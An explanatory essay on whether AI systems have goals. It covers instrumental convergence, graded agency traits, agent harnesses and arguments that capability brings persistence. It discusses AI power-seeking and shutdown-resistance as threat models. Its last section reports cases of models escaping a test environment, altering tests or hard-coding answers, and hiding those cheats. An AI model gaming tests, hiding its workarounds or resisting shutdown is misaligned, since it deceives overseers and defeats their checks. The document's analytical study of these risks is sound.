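# Goal-directedness as several graded traits, and which of them useful AI products need

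## What it means for an AI system to have goals

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. A thermostat has a little of it, since it keeps a room near one temperature by switching a heater on and off. A satellite navigator has somewhat more, because it picks a new route when traffic builds up on the old one, and people have a good deal more than either. Companies now sell AI systems that write software, manage files and submit expense claims with little help. Whether those systems have goals, and of what kind, matters to buyers who want the work finished and to researchers who worry about what a very capable system might do to finish it.

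### The argument that capable AI will seek power

Much of the worry goes back to a philosophical argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, that is, a goal it holds for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could in principle be to count the grains of sand on one island. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals, so Bostrom expected many intelligent agents to pursue them.

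Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can act to achieve it later if it is still running, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to protect the goal from change, because it would stop working toward the old goal if that goal were rewritten. The usual list of such aims also includes self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 about "basic drives" in advanced AI.

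That reasoning applies only if a system's goals are large enough to benefit from power and the system is persistent enough to pursue it. A system whose goal ends with the current answer gains nothing from still running next week, and one whose goal is a single tidy spreadsheet has little use for a data centre. However, the wording of a goal does not determine its size. Settling a single mathematical conjecture sounds modest, but a system that aims for the highest possible probability of settling it could use any amount of computing power.

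The strength of the thesis is in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to reach them (Goal Realization).
- Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power (Goal Pursuit).
- Many would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity (Catastrophic Goal Pursuit).

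The step from the first claim to the second already needs an argument. Thorstad remarks that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. The case for catastrophe depends on the last claim, and he argues that neither of the leading defences of that claim establishes it.

One informal defence is that developers reward a system for a stand-in for what they want, and the system learns the stand-in without anyone noticing. Thorstad accepts that this happens, but finds the known cases mild or confined to very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This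 is weak evidence, because the model's ability to state the objection doesn't show how a system would behave over a long task with real tools.

The other defence is a family of theorems, most of which build on work by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. In a simple example, an agent can either enter a room with several onward paths or shut down, which the mathematics represents as a state with no exit. Whatever values the states are given, at least as many ways of shuffling those values among them favour the room as favour shutdown, because the room leads to more states that could have a high value. Thorstad objects that developers do not assign values by shuffling, so the count is weak evidence about any system they train. He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents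 should now choose Dreamland, so either the danger is easy to fix or the number of available options is a poor guide to behaviour.

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis on an agent with randomly chosen desires. According to Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, such weak assumptions support only a few convergent aims: keeping options open, keeping current goals and leaving less of the future to chance.

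These objections count against the idea that nearly any goal leads to disaster, but much less against the narrower claim that a system with far-reaching and lasting goals has some reason to protect itself and gather resources. The danger therefore depends heavily on what goals AI systems have, if they have any.

### Design objective and own goal

A system can be good at something without aiming at it. For example, an ant helps maintain an elaborate colony by following instincts that evolution gave it, without needing a picture of the whole colony.

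Machine learning produces the same gap. Developers choose a measure of performance that expresses the design objective, and a learning algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the network scores well on that measure. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls what training optimises a system to do its "purpose", and reserves "goal" for what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Every trained system has a purpose, but whether it also has a goal is an open question in each case. A video recommender trained to keep people on a website may have no goal about how long they stay. It may only have learned which clip tends to follow which.

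When a system acquires something like a goal, that goal may differ from the one its designers intended. In an experiment that Thorstad recounts, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required collecting keys. When they moved it to an environment with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Because the agent had always needed keys to earn its reward, researchers could not tell from the reward alone whether it was pursuing keys or opened chests.

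### Older ways of deciding what has a goal

Several established ideas offer to settle such cases. Each has a defect that matters for present-day systems.

The oldest in formal use is the expected-utility maximiser, which comes from the work of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It is an idealised agent that scores every possible outcome on one fixed scale, its utility function, and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted score:

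expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × utility of the outcome)

Suppose a delivery robot assigns a utility of 10 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. A fast route with an 80% chance of punctuality has an expected utility of 8, and a slow route with a 95% chance has 9.5, so the robot maximises expected utility by taking the slow one. But almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even a machine that twitches at random is a perfect maximiser of a function that gives 1 to exactly that series of twitches and 0 to everything else. Some theorists argue that capable agents will come to resemble ideal maximisers because inconsistent choices leave them worse off, but calling a system a maximiser without specifying its utility function rules out no behaviour and so predicts none. The label also can't describe a system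 as pursuing a goal badly.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and keeps doing so as long as the predictions are right. This works well for a chess program, since everyone knows that chess programs play to win. It works much less well for a neural network with a trillion parameters, because its goals are uncertain and the observer needs a fair idea of the likely goals before the observer can use this method to predict anything.

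MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, keep the "as if" account and add an experiment. In their example, Mr Jones waters his lawn to keep it green. Suppose someone replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water. If he then waters less, the state of the grass was driving his behaviour, whereas a timer would have kept watering as before. The test is useful because it can show degrees of goal-directedness, since a system may adapt quickly or slowly, and to few changes or many. The experimenter still has to guess which outcomes to vary.

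Hubinger and colleagues instead define an optimiser by its internal workings. On their definition, a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly within it. Behaviour that happens to maximise some objective is not enough. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this a very mechanistic definition and mentioned Dennett's stance among the alternatives. Training can then involve two optimisers. The learning algorithm, or base optimiser, searches through possible networks, and the network it produces may itself search through possible plans. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that does this a mesa-optimiser, though "learned optimiser" is a plainer name.

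That definition excludes the twitching machine, but the words "represented explicitly" are a problem. Nobody can point to the part of a human brain that stores an objective function, yet people surely have goals. The definition also groups a person planning a career with a simple procedure that improves its answer by small local steps. And it can miss the behaviour that prompted the worry, because a small network that runs no search can learn to head for the nearest key.

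The last idea divides AI systems into tools and agents. Both work out how to achieve something, but a tool reports the plan to a person, while an agent carries it out. For example, a navigation tool shows the quickest route home on a map, while an agent drives the car there. This distinction is useful for describing products but reveals little about goals, because a developer can often turn a tool into an agent by replacing "display the plan" with "execute the plan". A system that only reports could also act on the world through its reader, if it chose its words for their effect on that person.

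### How a present-day agent is put together

Current products routinely make that conversion. The same language model can answer questions in a chat window or work through a task as an agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use, deciding for itself how to achieve what the user wants.

The model is a neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can read a photographed receipt, but to file it, the model needs surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, distinguishes the harness from the environment and the platform. The environment is the set of files, browsers and databases where the agent acts, and the platform is the channel through which a customer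 gets the agent.

The harness runs a loop. It assembles the instructions, the user's request and the record of work so far, and sends them to the model. The model replies with either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as searching a folder. If its permission rules allow the action, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This continues until the task is finished, a person needs to decide something, or the loop reaches its limit. Liu found such a limit in every harness he reviewed, since an agent without one can loop indefinitely and use up its budget.

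**Example – Submitting receipts from a business trip**

Anthropic describes a user who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a trip. Claude plans the steps: transcribe each photo, extract the amount and the vendor, choose a category, and enter the claim in the company's system. Claude then works through the steps in order.

The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap or what other rules may apply, so it pauses to ask the user whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. The user agrees, and Claude reads the policy, adjusts the plan and continues.

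Customers mostly don't see the instructions that open such a session. Willison, a programmer who blogs about coding agents, notes that these "system prompts" can be hundreds of lines long. He adds that most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and that the most powerful ones let the model run code.

Memory also sits largely outside the model. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task the harness discards stale tool results and has a model summarise the rest, a process engineers call compaction. Knowledge meant to last longer goes into ordinary files, which the harness gives the model in later sessions. A company can change how its agent behaves by editing one of these files, without retraining the model.

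Permissions are a separate matter. They determine an agent's autonomy, meaning how much it may do without a person's approval. In some of Anthropic's products, a user can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". Autonomy therefore depends on the deployment, and the same model may have a lot of it in one office and almost none in another.

Some products sold as agents follow a script. In what Liu calls an agentic workflow, the developer writes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in parts of it. In a harness, the developer sets the conditions and the model chooses the sequence. Many products combine the two, with a fixed overall procedure that gives the model some freedom at particular steps.

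The software around a model, called the harness, can greatly change its results. Liu cites an early demonstration with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, which solved 48.1% of a standard set of programming problems when used directly and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work. The second score was higher than its successor GPT-4 managed without a loop. Those models are long out of date and the size of the gain may not carry over, but Liu reports that the harness also matters in more recent tests, which hold the tasks fixed and vary only the harness.

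An agent may stay on course through a long job because of its training, or because the harness keeps showing it a file of unfinished steps. This makes it harder to say what the model itself is like. The explanation can also change between releases. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns developers that a harness is built on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

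### What buyers are paying for

Commercial demand is part of the argument about power. One premise of Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad examines, is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful, agentic systems. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the incentives are strong, and mention systems that could research topics independently or even run companies. But they point out that navigation systems and content recommenders are somewhat goal-directed and show no drive to preserve themselves. They ask whether designers could keep most of the benefits of AI, with a fraction of the danger, by building agents that are only partly goal-directed.

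If goal-directedness divides into planning depth, choice by results, goal scale, coherence, flexibility and self-awareness, which of these traits do people pay for? The firm with the hotel receipts clearly benefits from an agent that can plan several steps and recover when one fails. It is much less clear that the firm benefits from an agent with views about the company's finances ten years from now.

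## The view that goal-directedness consists of separate, graded traits

Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed the six traits in 2020. He thought the older accounts, such as utility functions and Dennett's intentional stance, gave too little detail about how a goal-directed system thinks, so he divided goal-directedness into six abilities. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of another.

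### What each trait is, and what its absence looks like

Self-awareness, in Ngo's sense, is a system's understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It implies nothing about consciousness. A system that learns only from abstract third-person data might build a very detailed model of the world that leaves out itself and its output, though people find it hard to imagine intelligence without a first-person point of view. Ngo suggests that an advanced language model or physics model could be like this. For example, a program that forecasts a bank's chances of failure might not account for customers who withdraw their money after reading the forecast.

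A system with planning depth considers a wide range of action sequences, including long ones, before it acts. Ngo expects highly intelligent systems to be able to do this by default, though, like people, they may not always use the ability. Developers could train a system to consider only restricted kinds of plan. For example, a question-answering system might only consider plans of the form "work out this part, then work out that part", however good it is at each part.

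A system has the trait Ngo calls consequentialism if it chooses between plans mainly by how good their outcomes look. This differs from the moral theory of the same name, which is about right and wrong. A system without the trait follows rules or acts according to a role. People choose partly by outcomes, but they often obey a rule even when breaking it would benefit them.

*Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, distinguishes habitual from goal-directed control, which makes it easier to test whether a system chooses actions by their results. Under habitual control, a system repeats actions it has learned tend to work in a given situation. Under goal-directed control, it keeps separate records of how good each outcome is and which actions lead to it, then takes the action with the highest expected value. Both kinds of system can behave identically until an outcome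 loses its value. Psychologists test animals by spoiling a food they used to like and watching whether they still press the lever that delivered it, as an animal acting from habit would.

Goal scale is how sensitive a system's choices are to effects that are far away or far in the future. An agent with small-scale goals may ignore the long-term effects of its actions. Training environments are always small compared with the world, so Ngo reasons that a system could acquire large-scale goals only by extending what it learned in training to bigger settings. He considers this trait crucial for AI systems that act in the real world.

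A coherent system is unified in pursuing the plan it judges best. People fall short of this when an impulse conflicts with a considered aim, or when their goals change over the years. Human inner conflict may be an accident of evolution, but Ngo does not rule out that an AI system could develop semi-independent parts with similar results. He finds coherence easiest to picture in a group, where members may share a goal more or less fully and coordinate well or badly. A group trained mainly to cooperate could be goal-directed even if no member is very goal-directed alone, so a description of a team of agents needs to cover the team as well as the model.

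Flexibility is the ability to change a plan when circumstances change. An inflexible system carries on with the old pattern. Ngo calls this "sphexish" behaviour, after *Sphex*, a digger wasp that supposedly repeats the same nest-checking routine each time someone moves its prey. Such a system might arise where one plan made at the start is usually enough, or in a team where many AI systems draw up the plan and the one that carries it out can't rethink it very well. "Flexibility" can also mean the ability to work across many kinds of task, which Ngo counts as part of general intelligence.

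### Where familiar systems fall

A calculator probably has none of the six traits. Ngo says a satellite navigator has choice by results to a limited extent, and perhaps a trace of some other traits. Most animals have self-awareness, coherence and choice by results to various degrees. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people on a wide range of tasks, is traditionally pictured as having all six traits. A system that only answers questions could be quite capable without planning or choice by results.

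These placements are judgements. Ngo gives no units for any trait and no procedure for placing a new system, so two people who disagree about a product have no agreed way to decide who is right.

A system with a high level of every trait isn't necessarily dangerous, because the content of its goals matters too. Ngo points out that a highly goal-directed AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never seek power. An AI that wanted power for its own sake might seek it even with few of the six traits.

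### Whether goal-directedness needs training of its own

Ngo also argues that goal-directedness is a set of capabilities that won't arise unless training selects for them. A very intelligent system would acquire each trait more easily, but he can imagine language models that, without acquiring any of the six traits, improve enough to answer questions no person can.

He compares such a model to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but isn't very goal-directed in its own right. He also cites Moravec's paradox, which says that the skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. If that pattern continues, a developer might find it easier to build a system that does scientific research than one that wants things. People see understanding the world and changing it as closely linked, but perhaps only because evolution selected their ancestors for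 the ability to act.

The comparison with vision shows that a useful part can lack goals, but it is weaker than it looks because the visual system belongs to a person who has many goals. Moravec's paradox is a generalisation about past AI systems, and it gives no reason why wanting things, in particular, should be hard to build into an AI.

Ngo himself gave reasons for the opposing view. He argued that people developed general intelligence because they had to achieve things in an open-ended environment. If developers trained AI in a similar way, systems that thought about the long-term effects of their actions would generally do better, and competition between agents would reward adaptable planners even more. He also expected economic pressure to favour the most goal-directed systems.

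Current products don't easily settle the question. Chan, Salganik and colleagues noted in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) that many machine-learning researchers were already building increasingly agentic systems as an explicit goal. When developers select for a trait and then find it, they learn little about whether it would have appeared without that selection.

### Other lists of traits

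Several other researchers treat agency as a matter of degree with more than one dimension, but they divide it up differently. Chan and colleagues offer four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, "particularly in combination":

- underspecification, or how far a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
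- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if its designers built it for one quantifiable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time or involve predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the references and writes the text. A more agentic system would do all of this given only the topic.

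Dung distinguishes five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which Dung takes to involve having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They count a goal as more complex if it takes more steps, has more subgoals or involves more trade-offs. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which a system works well.

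The lists share words, which makes them look more alike than they are. Chan and colleagues and Dung, for example, use "goal-directedness" for a single entry, not for the whole set. The lists also mix facts about how a system thinks with facts about how someone has deployed it.

| List | Thinking and abilities | Deployment | Some of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence, flexibility | None | None |
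| Chan and colleagues | Goal-directedness, long-term planning | Directness of impact | Underspecification |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, planning, intentionality | Efficacy | Autonomy |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Goal complexity, generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |

A company can change the deployment entries without changing the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for autonomy, for instance, runs from systems that can act only as a person dictates to systems that nobody oversees. The AI Agent Index (2025), which documents 30 prominent agents, puts business agents at autonomy levels 1 to 2 in design and 3 to 5 in deployment. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design choice.

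Autonomy and agency can be completely separate. Chan and colleagues observe that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because their actions affect only the product they are making. Dung describes the reverse case, a person with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only by moving their eyes. Such a person lacks efficacy but still ranks high on every other dimension.

Dung's notion of autonomy combines different abilities and comes in degrees. A system has some autonomy if it can start acting without a prompt, which ChatGPT could not do. It has a lot if it also learns from experience and relies less on built-in knowledge. A company could use a timer to prompt the system automatically, but this would not make the system any better at learning.

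*Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* separates what an agent's design makes possible from the permissions it holds and from how it behaves. It draws a comparison with an employee who has full administrator access but, by policy, does only a narrow set of everyday tasks. For the same reason, it makes sense to record autonomy alongside an agency profile rather than in it. Otherwise, if an office tightened its approval rules, the agent itself would appear to have changed.

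### Why a profile is more useful than one score

Dung pictures an agency profile as a point in a space that has one axis for each dimension. That gives an exact rule for comparing two systems:

A has more agency than B if A is at least as high as B on every dimension, and higher on at least one.

Under Dung's rule, if each of two systems is higher than the other on some dimension, neither ranks above the other. This happens often. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel assigned levels to four now-old systems, which were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools; and a Waymo self-driving car. Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 because it is higher on three dimensions and equal on generality. But AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 (3 against 2) and less generality (1 against 3). The car is higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy (4 against 3 on both), equal on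 goal complexity and lower on generality (2 against 3). The rule also can't rank the car against ChatGPT-3.5, so three of the six pairs have no order.

Adding up the levels would rank the car above Claude, 14 to 13, but counting generality twice would tie them at 16. The levels provide no basis for choosing a weighting, because they only put systems in order on each trait. A step from 2 to 3 on autonomy has no fixed size to compare with a step from 2 to 3 on generality.

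Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale has the same weakness, since it combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. An agent with limited control over physical objects gets a 3, and so does an agent with moderate influence that has to work through people, though a safety inspector would want to tell them apart.

Adding the trait scores together is especially misleading about risk. Suppose two agents have scores from 0 to 5 for planning depth and goal scale. One has 5 for planning and 0 for scale, and the other has 3 and 2, so both total 5. The stronger planner cares about nothing beyond its current task, so it has little reason to gather money or computing power. The weaker planner has some reason to gather them and some ability to do it. Ngo likewise thinks that the argument about power-seeking depends on a combination of traits.

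Dung reaches a similar view about combinations. He thinks power-seeking requires some goal-directedness, and expects that a system would need long-term planning to disempower humanity. If the system had low autonomy or efficacy, people would have a chance to notice and stop helping it. However, he doesn't think this would make the system safe, because people could use it to harm others, or it could deceive the people it relied on or find ways to become more independent. He calls all his main claims about risk controversial and gives no formula for how the dimensions combine.

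A single score still has some use. When Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, asked whether intelligence is something a system can have more or less of, Ngo called that a good first approximation. He mentioned a parody paper arguing that "supersized machines" are impossible because size has several dimensions, such as height and weight. People can still sensibly call a machine bigger than a human. Goal-directedness can also be ranked this way in extreme cases, such as when comparing an AI that runs a company with a calculator. But buyers of AI products often need to know how a system rates on each trait. According to *Lost in Definition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the label "agentic AI" covers everything from basic chat assistants to complex autonomous workflows, which can leave organisations with capabilities that don't match their needs.

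### Whether the list is arbitrary

Researchers disagree about which traits belong on the list. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces disagreement about the word "agent" back to the 1990s, when two researchers warned that it might become "a noise term". Bent lists environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* lists intentionality, autonomy, adaptivity and sociality, meaning the ability to work with other agents and with people. Ngo's list does not include sociality. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, found that the field still had no single agreed set of attributes, and described Bent's temporal coherence as a recent addition that relates to memory.

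Bent also keeps a yes-or-no test that comes before grading. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning in several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Basic chatbots fail this test. The test would help with labelling products, but the last requirement can depend more on the harness than on the model. A developer who gives a notes file to a model without memory between interactions may turn it into an agent by this standard, even though the model may choose actions the same way as before.

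Ngo concedes much of the complaint. He writes that his six traits are not a precise or complete description, only a good starting point and the right type of analysis. This addresses the charge that something is missing, but doesn't justify including these six. Dung's standard is more helpful for that, since he defends his dimensions by their usefulness in describing and explaining differences between systems. Ngo's traits do fairly well by this standard, because removing any one of them leaves a recognisably different system, such as a forecaster that ignores its own influence or a planner that can't abandon a bad plan. Breadth across tasks is a more serious gap for anyone studying products, though the wider sense of flexibility covers it. Breadth affects both what a customer can do with a system and what the system might do by mistake.

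A harder problem is whether the traits are separate. Dung argues that his other four dimensions all presuppose some goal-directedness but are otherwise conceptually independent, so a system could in principle be high on any of them and low on the rest. In practice, he expects long-range planning to correlate closely with general intelligence. Ngo similarly told Filan that acting coherently over long periods is one angle on general intelligence, alongside coping with many environments and learning from few examples. He thought that these angles "kind of tie together" because they all require a system to get by without memorised answers. If so, a developer who trains for one trait may also get some of the others.

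### An agent that pays invoices

These distinctions are easier to apply to a single ordinary product, such as an agent that pays bills. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* lists paying bills among the administrative jobs for which developers have already built agents.

**Example – Checking and paying a company's invoices**

A company that makes kitchen furniture buys an agent to handle the several hundred invoices it receives each month. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads it and looks for a matching purchase order and delivery record. It compares the supplier's bank details with those on file, then schedules the payment before the due date. If something doesn't match, it writes to the supplier or asks someone in the accounts department.

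The company could draw up the agent's profile by asking what the job needs from each trait:

- Planning depth: can the agent deal with each invoice as it comes, or must it work out whether paying a large bill today will leave enough in the account for Friday's wages?
- Choice by results: if a supplier threatens to stop deliveries over an invoice that has no purchase order, should the agent follow the rule against paying it, or weigh up what would happen if the deliveries stopped?
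- Goal scale: should it care about getting this invoice right, about this month's accounts, or about the company's finances in ten years?
- Coherence: will it treat the same discrepancy in the same way on Monday and on Thursday, and does it matter if two copies of the agent disagree?
- Flexibility: can it cope when a supplier merges with another firm and starts sending invoices in a new format? Does the company also want it to negotiate contracts?
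- Self-awareness: does it need to know that it is an AI system with access to a bank account, and that a fraudster might write an invoice specifically to fool it?

Some of these questions are about what the agent can do, and others are about what the company would want it to do. The answers may differ, because the supplier may have built the agent on a general model that can plan much further ahead than the accounts department needs.

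The company also has to decide how much the agent may pay without a person's approval. This limit concerns autonomy, so it is recorded separately from the profile. The finance director could raise the limit from £500 to £5,000 without changing how the agent plans or chooses.

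## The view that the traits arrive together

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree with Ngo. They expect a system good enough at difficult work to develop foresight, persistence and a stable aim, even if its developers never trained for them. If they are right, an invoice agent that recovers from every setback will also be harder for the furniture company to stop.

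### Money pumps

An older argument for this view is about consistency. Suppose the furniture company also has a purchasing agent, which holds one load of timber and can swap it for another. The agent prefers beech to ash, oak to beech, and ash to oak, and it will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with ash and £300. A dealer offers it beech, then oak, then ash, and it pays £1 each time. After one round it has the ash it began with and £297, and after 100 rounds it has the same ash and no money.

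Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function over the three timbers fits these preferences, because the scores would have to satisfy

u(oak) > u(beech) > u(ash) > u(oak)

and no number is greater than itself. The argument then goes from timber to AI in four steps:

- An agent with inconsistent preferences will sometimes pay for nothing.
- A capable agent, or the process that trains it, will find such losses and remove their cause.
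- An agent with no such inconsistencies left behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.
- A maximiser chooses actions for their outcomes and sticks to one scale of value, so choice by results and coherence both grow with ability.

The third step relies on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent can compare any two options, has no circular preferences and meets two further conditions on how it treats gambles, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function.

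Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). The theorem puts no limit on what the utility function is about. If the function can score whole histories of the world, then even the purchasing agent maximises some utility function, and so does the machine that twitches at random. An observer who calls the agent exploited has already assumed that it cares about timber and money. The argument therefore depends on assuming that the agent has goals about outcomes, so it can't show that the agent has them. Shah accepted that AI systems might still have goals, but he argued that the reasons to expect them must come from somewhere else, such as what developers choose to build.

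Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that a system becomes coherent by repairing its preferences. She imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, but now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, so its preferences are still circular and exactly as incoherent as before.

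Dropping the preference for pears over apples would have been a better repair, because it would have broken the circle. But the system could find that repair only by looking at all its preferences together. It also has little reason to look unless someone exploits the circle, and most purchasing agents will never meet a dealer who offers the series of swaps needed to do so. The coherence argument shows that some inconsistencies can be expensive, but finding out how coherent real models are requires measurement.

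### Obstacles and wanting

Soares makes a different argument that doesn't use a theorem. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he defines wanting by behaviour, regardless of feelings. An AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

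A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody can list in advance. To finish it, a system has to work out what has gone wrong, find a way around it and return to the original target. Soares uses "wanting" to mean this return to the same target, whatever gets in the way. He therefore regards success at long tasks and wanting, which are both matters of degree, as more or less the same fact. He thinks it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for the first to grow without the second.

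Soares has argued that a complete plan, written beforehand so that nothing needs to track the target during the work, would be far too big. A project with ten decision points and three possible results at each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths through it, and real projects have many more. A system that checks each result and replans is much more practical.

This argument links planning depth, choice by results, coherence and flexibility, but it gives much less reason to expect large-scale goals to come with them. A reader who replied to Soares showed this with the example of chess. A chess program steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and Soares counts that as some degree of wanting. But if the opponent tips over the board, the program does nothing. It plans many moves ahead, but its goal doesn't extend beyond the game.

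Soares also claims that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it on, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. For example, evolution selected people for having descendants, but people invented birth control. A system that had the wrong target and was very good at removing obstacles might treat anyone who tried to shut it down as another obstacle. That would require some self-awareness and a goal that extended past the shutdown, as well as persistence.

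The most common reply to Soares was that the persistence could come from the loop around the model. If the harness of the hotel-receipts agent prompts the model for a new step after each setback, the whole product keeps returning to its target and so fits Soares's definition. The model would work just as readily toward a different target if the next request named one. One commenter accused Soares of switching between two meanings of "want". A user can change what this product "wants" by rewriting the prompt, but arguments about dangerous AI concern wants that people can't control.

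Defenders of Soares answered that people should worry about the whole product, since that is what acts on the world. That is fair, and a harness with a harmful target and a capable model could do a lot of damage. But the target's location matters to a buyer, because an accounts department can rewrite an instruction in a file but not an aim that training has built into the model.

Another suggestion was to train the system on a supervisor's ratings and never reward the final result. In a six-month job, the supervisor could rate each hour of work by how sensible it looked. The system might then learn to do work that a supervisor would approve of, without learning to pursue a particular outcome six months away. The commenter who proposed this conceded that such a system could perform worse than one trained on results, but thought it unclear by how much.

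One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, he gave an 85% chance that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But he admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept, so good novels alone would not have settled the disagreement. Another commenter replied that this problem of definition was almost the whole disagreement.

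A later review restates the main point of Soares's post. Language models don't seem to try hard to achieve long-term goals on their own, which reassures people who worry about safety but disappoints investors who want an AI that can found companies. Making the models pursue such goals would help the investors but make the safety problem worse. The reviewer still saw ways to avoid disaster, even if ability and wanting are linked. A system might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish the job, or its wants might not carry over to situations where it could gain by turning on people. Developers could also decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals without a person involved.

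### What training rewards

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related claim about training in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplements. One supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, says that building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. "Want" again refers to behaviour, such as anticipating obstacles and staying focused on an outcome.

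Developers reward good results, and training strengthens whatever habits produced them. On a task with one obstacle, a system that gets past 90% of obstacles does nearly as well as one that gets past 99%. If the task has ten obstacles in a row, the first system finishes about 35% of the time and the second about 90%. Longer tasks therefore reward persistence much more strongly, and even a developer who only wants the tasks done will select for it. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI companies will produce increasingly driven systems as they pursue goals such as curing ageing. *The Road to Wanting* extends the idea to amoebas and thermostats, arguing that anything that steers the world successfully has to behave a little as if it wants something.

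*Aren't AIs just tools?*, another of the supplements, describes several incidents with older models as evidence. OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it had to write code to pass certain tests, sometimes just returned the expected answers or altered the tests. Some users said it also hid these cheats in other files. Neither the users nor Anthropic had asked it to cheat or to hide the cheating.

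These incidents show that training on results can produce behaviour that nobody requested, but they are weaker evidence of a general drive. A model that returns the answer a test expects has found a way to do less work, and it may have no aim beyond passing the test. According to the supplement, AI companies are also trying to build agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them. Those efforts could explain any extra drive in newer models.

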